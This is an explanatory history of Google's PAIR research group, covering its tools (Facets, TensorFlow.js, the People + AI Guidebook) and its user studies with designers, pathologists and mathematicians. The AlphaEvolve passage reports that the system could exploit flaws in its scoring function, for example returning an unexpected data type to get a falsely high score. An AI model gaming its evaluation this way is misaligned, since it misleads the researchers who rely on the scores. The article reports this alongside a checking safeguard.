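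On 30 March 2018, deeplearn.js became part of TensorFlow, Google's main machine-learning software. In *Introducing TensorFlow.js*, Gordon and Robinson (2018) described the new project as the successor to deeplearn.js, which became its lower-level part under the name TensorFlow.js Core. On top of Core, the team added ready-made layers that let programmers assemble a network without writing out the matrix operations. They also added tools for importing models built in Python.

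Teaching provides the best evidence that this widened access. Teachable Machine, a Google website where visitors train an image classifier with their webcam and no code, had more than 450,000 unique visits by the time of the 2019 paper. Smilkov and colleagues also cite an MIT course in which undergraduates used PAIR's software to build deep-learning models in JavaScript. Abelson, PAIR's visiting professor, was one of the course's two creators. Visits don't measure how much people learned, but so many people probably wouldn't have tried the site if they had needed to install Python first.

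### The PAIR-code account

PAIR published the source code for both tools on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the account PAIR-code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the Facets repository as created on 7 July 2017, three days before the launch. PAIR chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the legal notices.

The README also carried the disclaimer "This is not an official Google product", which was odd for software Google had just announced on its own blog. The programmer Simon Willison recommended Facets that October for any large dataset, in machine learning or elsewhere, but quoted the disclaimer and added "whatever that means". It most likely meant that Google did not promise to maintain or support the software as it would a commercial product. deeplearn.js had the same disclaimer.

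Neither project stayed active under PAIR-code. deeplearn.js moved to the TensorFlow account. Its old repository is now archived, and Ecosyste.ms lists its last change as August 2019. Development continued in the main TensorFlow.js repository. PAIR-code kept only a small program, since deprecated, for loading old models.

Facets lasted longer. Its last code change was on 24 May 2023, the same day Google released the last version of its Python package, *facets-overview 1.1.1* (2023). PAIR has since archived the repository, so people can still copy the code but can't submit changes. The final README still lists the limitation to Chrome as a known issue. In October 2024, Facets had 7,356 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* continues to list visualization libraries for large datasets among the group's tools, although nobody is developing Facets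 any more.

The PAIR-code account remained in use, and it later hosted the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), originally called the Language Interpretability Tool. PAIR describes LIT as a program for examining a trained model's behavior on text, images or tables, for instance to find the kinds of examples it handles badly. It extends the work of Facets from data to models, since a model trained on perfect data may still make strange mistakes. By June 2026, LIT had 3,636 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms.

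Two newer projects have little to do with inspecting datasets. Deliberate Lab, whose repository dates from February 2024, lets researchers run live online experiments in which both people and language models take part. Lumi, from July 2025, uses AI to help people read scientific papers. Deliberate Lab had only 69 stars in the 2026 index and Lumi had 184, but stars are a poor measure of use. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) reports that 88 experimenters and 9,195 participants used the platform over 12 months.

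## September 2017 to 2026: what became of the launch plans

PAIR held its first symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 26 September 2017, eleven weeks after the launch. Google (2017) billed it as a forum where academics, researchers and artists could discuss how people and AI interact. About 100 people came, perhaps half of them from Google, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference*, which is also a hurried paraphrase.

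John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, opened with three themes. The first was interpretability, the study of how and why a model produces its outputs. He showed a photo that a model had recognized as a fireboat, and an image indicating that the model had relied on the jets of water. The second was controllability, by which he seems to have meant mainly control over what a model learns from its data. He showed a tool for inspecting data, apparently Facets, and pointed out that people in different cultures draw a chair differently. The third was accessibility, or who gets to use the technology. Google had given TensorFlow away, and people had used it for things Google would never have thought of, such as tracking cows.

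Viégas and Wattenberg then described PAIR themselves. They said that machine learning might turn out to differ from ordinary software as much as software differs from hardware, and that PAIR would publish research, work across disciplines and teach. Viégas's examples of teaching were TensorFlow Playground, which was older than PAIR, and *Distill*, an online journal that explained machine learning with visualizations. Holbrook spoke about human-centered machine learning, and the other talks covered subjects such as personal robots and how people make sense of news-feed algorithms. PAIR held another symposium, for UX, on 20 March 2018, where one speaker asked whether the future of work was artisanal cheese. Google (2018) gave the event a Zurich hashtag.

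The founders also announced that PAIR was giving grants to university faculty. Google Brain's residency, a training program for researchers, would take more people interested in design and human-computer interaction, some of them in Cambridge. This matches what The Verge had reported in July. There seems to be no public list of the grants or of the residents who came from design, so it is hard to tell whether this support was substantial or just a handful of awards.

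### Guidelines for designers

The launch post had promised guidelines for designing AI interfaces. They took almost 22 months. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) appeared on 8 May 2019 as a free website, with advice drawn from more than a hundred people in Google's product teams, industry and academia. It has six chapters, each with a worksheet, in roughly the order in which a team would need them. Google PAIR's *Chapters* (2019) summarizes them:

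- User Needs + Defining Success asks whether AI offers users anything they couldn't get otherwise, and what the team should reward the model for.
- Data Collection + Evaluation is about deciding what data those needs require, finding it and tuning the model.
- Mental Models covers how to introduce the system to users and prepare them for it to change over time.
- Explainability + Trust covers how to explain the system, and whether and when to show how confident the model is.
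- Feedback + Control deals with ways for users to correct the system, which can also improve the model.
- Errors + Graceful Failure is about diagnosing mistakes and telling users what they can do next.

Much of this expands the seven steps that Lovejoy and Holbrook published in 2017. The chapters on explanation and failure go furthest beyond them. In a 2021 update, Google PAIR added short design patterns, a workshop kit and case studies of products such as Google Photos, Google Flights and BenchSci's search tool for biomedical researchers. The case studies are weak evidence that the Guidebook shaped those products, because Google PAIR's *Case Studies* describes them as work done "with or in the spirit of the Guidebook".

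The best evidence of how people use the Guidebook is *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 31 designers, UX researchers and product managers from 14 organizations, 16 of them at Google. The researchers expected to hear about product design, and most participants recalled cases where the advice had influenced a product. But they also used the Guidebook to teach colleagues and win arguments. One had given a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Others cited it when engineers doubted their recommendations, since a published guideline carries more weight than one designer's opinion. Eleven of the 23 product teams had written their own AI design guidance, using the Guidebook as a benchmark.

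Participants referred most to the chapter on explanation and trust and least to the one on data. Most of them worked with models that somebody else had already trained, and of the 20 who were not managers, only three had helped collect the original training data. PAIR had begun by stressing that engineers must debug their data, but the designers who read its advice rarely had any say over the data.

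They did want more help choosing the right problem. One product manager described a data science team that was predicting when a search would finish loading all its results. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three. Another participant said many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so there was seldom a chance to ask whether they needed it. Lovejoy and Holbrook had put that question near the top of their list in 2017, but a designer can't act on their advice if a manager has already decided to use machine learning.

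Yildirim and colleagues didn't set out to test whether the Guidebook makes products better. Participants often believed that it had improved theirs, but several didn't know how to measure the improvement. The sample was also favorable, because the researchers recruited only people who had experience with the Guidebook, partly through personal contacts, and all 31 had become advocates for it. Two of the researchers had helped develop such guidelines, though they did not conduct the interviews. So the study is good evidence that some professionals found the Guidebook useful, but it can't show how many designers tried it and gave up.

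### Designers in a research team

PAIR also tried placing UX staff in a machine-learning research group for three months, in a program that Holbrook described in 2019. The first full-time cohort worked with scientists who were building generative models to help people compose music. The program aimed to bring in users' needs while the scientists were still creating a model, because designers usually arrive when it is nearly finished and can change only its interface.

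Holbrook's paper covers the program's structure, the group's difficulties and practical advice on how designers and scientists can communicate. Holbrook had a stake in the program, and the paper concerns only one cohort, in an unusually design-friendly field. A music model has no right answer to aim for, so its makers need to know what musicians want. Embedding designers with scientists who were trying to raise a score on a standard benchmark would have been a harder test. There seems to be no public record of how many cohorts followed or whether any model changed as a result.

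### Domain experts: pathologists and mathematicians

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) was one of the most careful studies of domain experts published after the launch. Its authors included Wattenberg, Viégas, Smilkov and Michael Terry, who later co-led PAIR.

When pathologists are unsure how severe a cancer is, they often look for similar images from earlier patients. A neural network can search for these automatically, but its idea of similarity may not be the doctor's. It might match two images because both contain a lot of connective tissue, when the doctor cares about one small gland. Cai and colleagues met regularly with three pathologists over several months and built SMILY, a search program with three ways to correct the network:

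1. The doctor crops the image to the part that matters, and the program searches for that part alone.
2. The doctor marks good results, and the program averages their embeddings (their positions in the network's space) and searches near the average.
3. The doctor moves a slider for a medical concept, such as "fused glands", to get more or less of it.

The sliders, like the custom view in the Embedding Projector, rely on meaningful directions. Pathologists labeled images that contained fused glands, and a simple classifier found the boundary that best separated those images from others in the network's 128-dimensional space. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, V, represented fused glands. If the doctor's image is at point q and the slider is at +0.5, the program searches around q + 0.5V instead of q. About 20 labeled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set, and the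 network did not need retraining.

In a first test, pathologists rated how strongly each set of results showed the concept, on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which sets came from the sliders. The average was 5.4 with the sliders and 2.6 without them. The method sometimes failed. At its maximum, the fused-glands slider returned some images of harmless tissue with small dots that looked like fused glands.

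Twelve other pathologists then each assessed six prostate images that earlier doctors had disagreed about, three with SMILY and three with a plain grid of similar images. They rated both on the same 7-point scale.

| Average rating | SMILY | Plain grid |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
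| Would continue using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All twelve doctors preferred SMILY. Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. They describe the tools as better "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is too strong, because twelve doctors with three images each make only 36 diagnoses per interface. If, for illustration, about 70% of diagnoses were correct, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a serious loss or gain. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

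The gap matters because the doctors' trust rose, which could lead them to keep using a helpful system they would otherwise have abandoned, or to accept misleading matches. The pathologists also used the sliders to probe the algorithm and work out whether a mistake was the algorithm's or their own, which gives some reason for optimism. The study showed that experts liked having control, but it did not establish whether patients would benefit.

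Viégas and Wattenberg were still working on tools for experts in 2026. They and Lucas Dixon, another former leader of PAIR, co-wrote *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 11 mathematicians who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of a problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores answers. Language models then keep rewriting the program, often for days, to try to raise its score.

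The hard part is stating the problem. For the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball at once, Google's in-house experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when asked to improve a search procedure and its starting points together, within a time limit, than when asked for the final arrangement directly. It could also exploit flaws in the scoring function, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that produced a falsely high score. So Bäuerle and colleagues built an interface with an AI assistant that helps set up the experiment, a quick test run, and a second AI that checks for known exploits before the user commits to an expensive search.

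The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, found new solutions to a range of problems and published several papers. These results are more tangible than questionnaire ratings, though much of the success must be due to AlphaEvolve itself. Bäuerle and colleagues call working out what to ask for "intentmaking". They compare AlphaEvolve to a scientific instrument, much as Wattenberg had described the Embedding Projector.

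### Everyday users

PAIR's work for everyday users included AI Explorables, interactive essays on subjects such as why a model can be confident and wrong. Dixon and Terry presented them as a way to make machine learning easier to understand. No one seems to have published a test of what readers learn from them.

In 2019 Google put the Bach Doodle on its homepage, where anyone could enter a few notes and have a model turn them into four-part music in the style of Bach. Magenta, a Google project on generative models for creative work, later studied novice composers with PAIR's help. The novices found it hard to judge or edit the music when the model wrote too much at once, and some disliked having to "roll the dice" until something good came up. The researchers responded with COCOCO, an editor that let users request only a bass line, for example, or make the music sound sadder. In a comparison,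 COCOCO users felt more in control and had a stronger sense that the music was theirs.

Another of these studies looked at pairs of people composing music together. The model helped strangers get started and kept disagreements friendly, but the partners engaged less with each other's ideas. Some felt they had become curators of the music rather than its composers.

A later system, Gensors, let people set up a home camera by describing what it should watch for, such as a toddler getting into mischief. Google Research's *Michael Terry* page lists a study in which 12 participants reported more control and found it easier to explain what they wanted. Like the composers, the participants were trying out a tool for researchers. These studies support the claim that people prefer AI they can steer, but they didn't test the launch post's larger hope that AI would work for as many people as possible.

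The promise to "democratize" AI came closer to fulfillment, but mostly because large language models let people build things by describing them in ordinary words. PAIR contributed to MakerSuite, a Google tool for building prototypes from written prompts, and Dixon and Terry credited the tool with cutting the work from months to minutes. They also reported that a classifier for abusive comments could work with as few as 80 examples, so a small organization could make its own. By 2025, Holbrook was telling UX researchers that just about any of them should be able to build a prototype.

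### Leaders and place in Google

In May 2023, Dixon and Terry led PAIR together, and it was part of Google Research's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team. Google had merged Brain, PAIR's old department, into Google DeepMind the month before, so PAIR had evidently not moved with the rest of Brain, at least at first.

Viégas and Wattenberg became professors at Harvard and kept posts at Google. Yildirim and colleagues list them at both Harvard and Google Research, and the 2026 study of mathematicians lists them at Google DeepMind. Holbrook led a UX team for responsible AI at Google, then moved to Meta, where he ran user research for responsible AI and later for generative AI. In 2025 he was head of UX research at Microsoft AI.

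Holbrook told User Interviews that while he was at Google, the movement for responsible AI "absorbed" the work on human-centered AI. The name of PAIR's 2023 department and his own job titles fit this account. The change was partly one of label, since he recalls that everyone began to call the existing work responsible AI. But the two terms suggest different questions. A responsible-AI team typically asks whether a product is unfair or harmful, and a product can pass that test even if nobody needs it. In 2023, the designers whom Yildirim and colleagues interviewed were still asking for help working out whether people needed a product. Holbrook returned to that question at Microsoft, where he banned his group from using trip planning as an example because it makes comfortable lives only slightly better. He has also considered replacing "human-centered" with "dignity-centered".

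It is less clear who runs PAIR now. Michael Terry's profile for the 2024 VL/HCC conference still describes him as its co-leader. An older version of Lucas Dixon's Google Research page says he works at Google DeepMind and co-leads PAIR, but the newer version says he used to co-lead PAIR and names no successor. Dixon now directs research on AI that runs on people's own devices, among other things.

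PAIR was still active in 2025. In *Lumi*, Zuo introduced the paper-reading tool as a new experiment from "Google's PAIR team". *Deliberate Lab*, the paper on PAIR's platform for online experiments, followed in October, though its lead authors gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind. On its website, PAIR calls itself "a multidisciplinary team at Google" without naming a department. The likeliest explanation is that most of the remaining work moved to DeepMind, though there seems to be no public announcement of this. The public record does not show who leads PAIR in 2026, how many people it has or which part of Google it belongs to.
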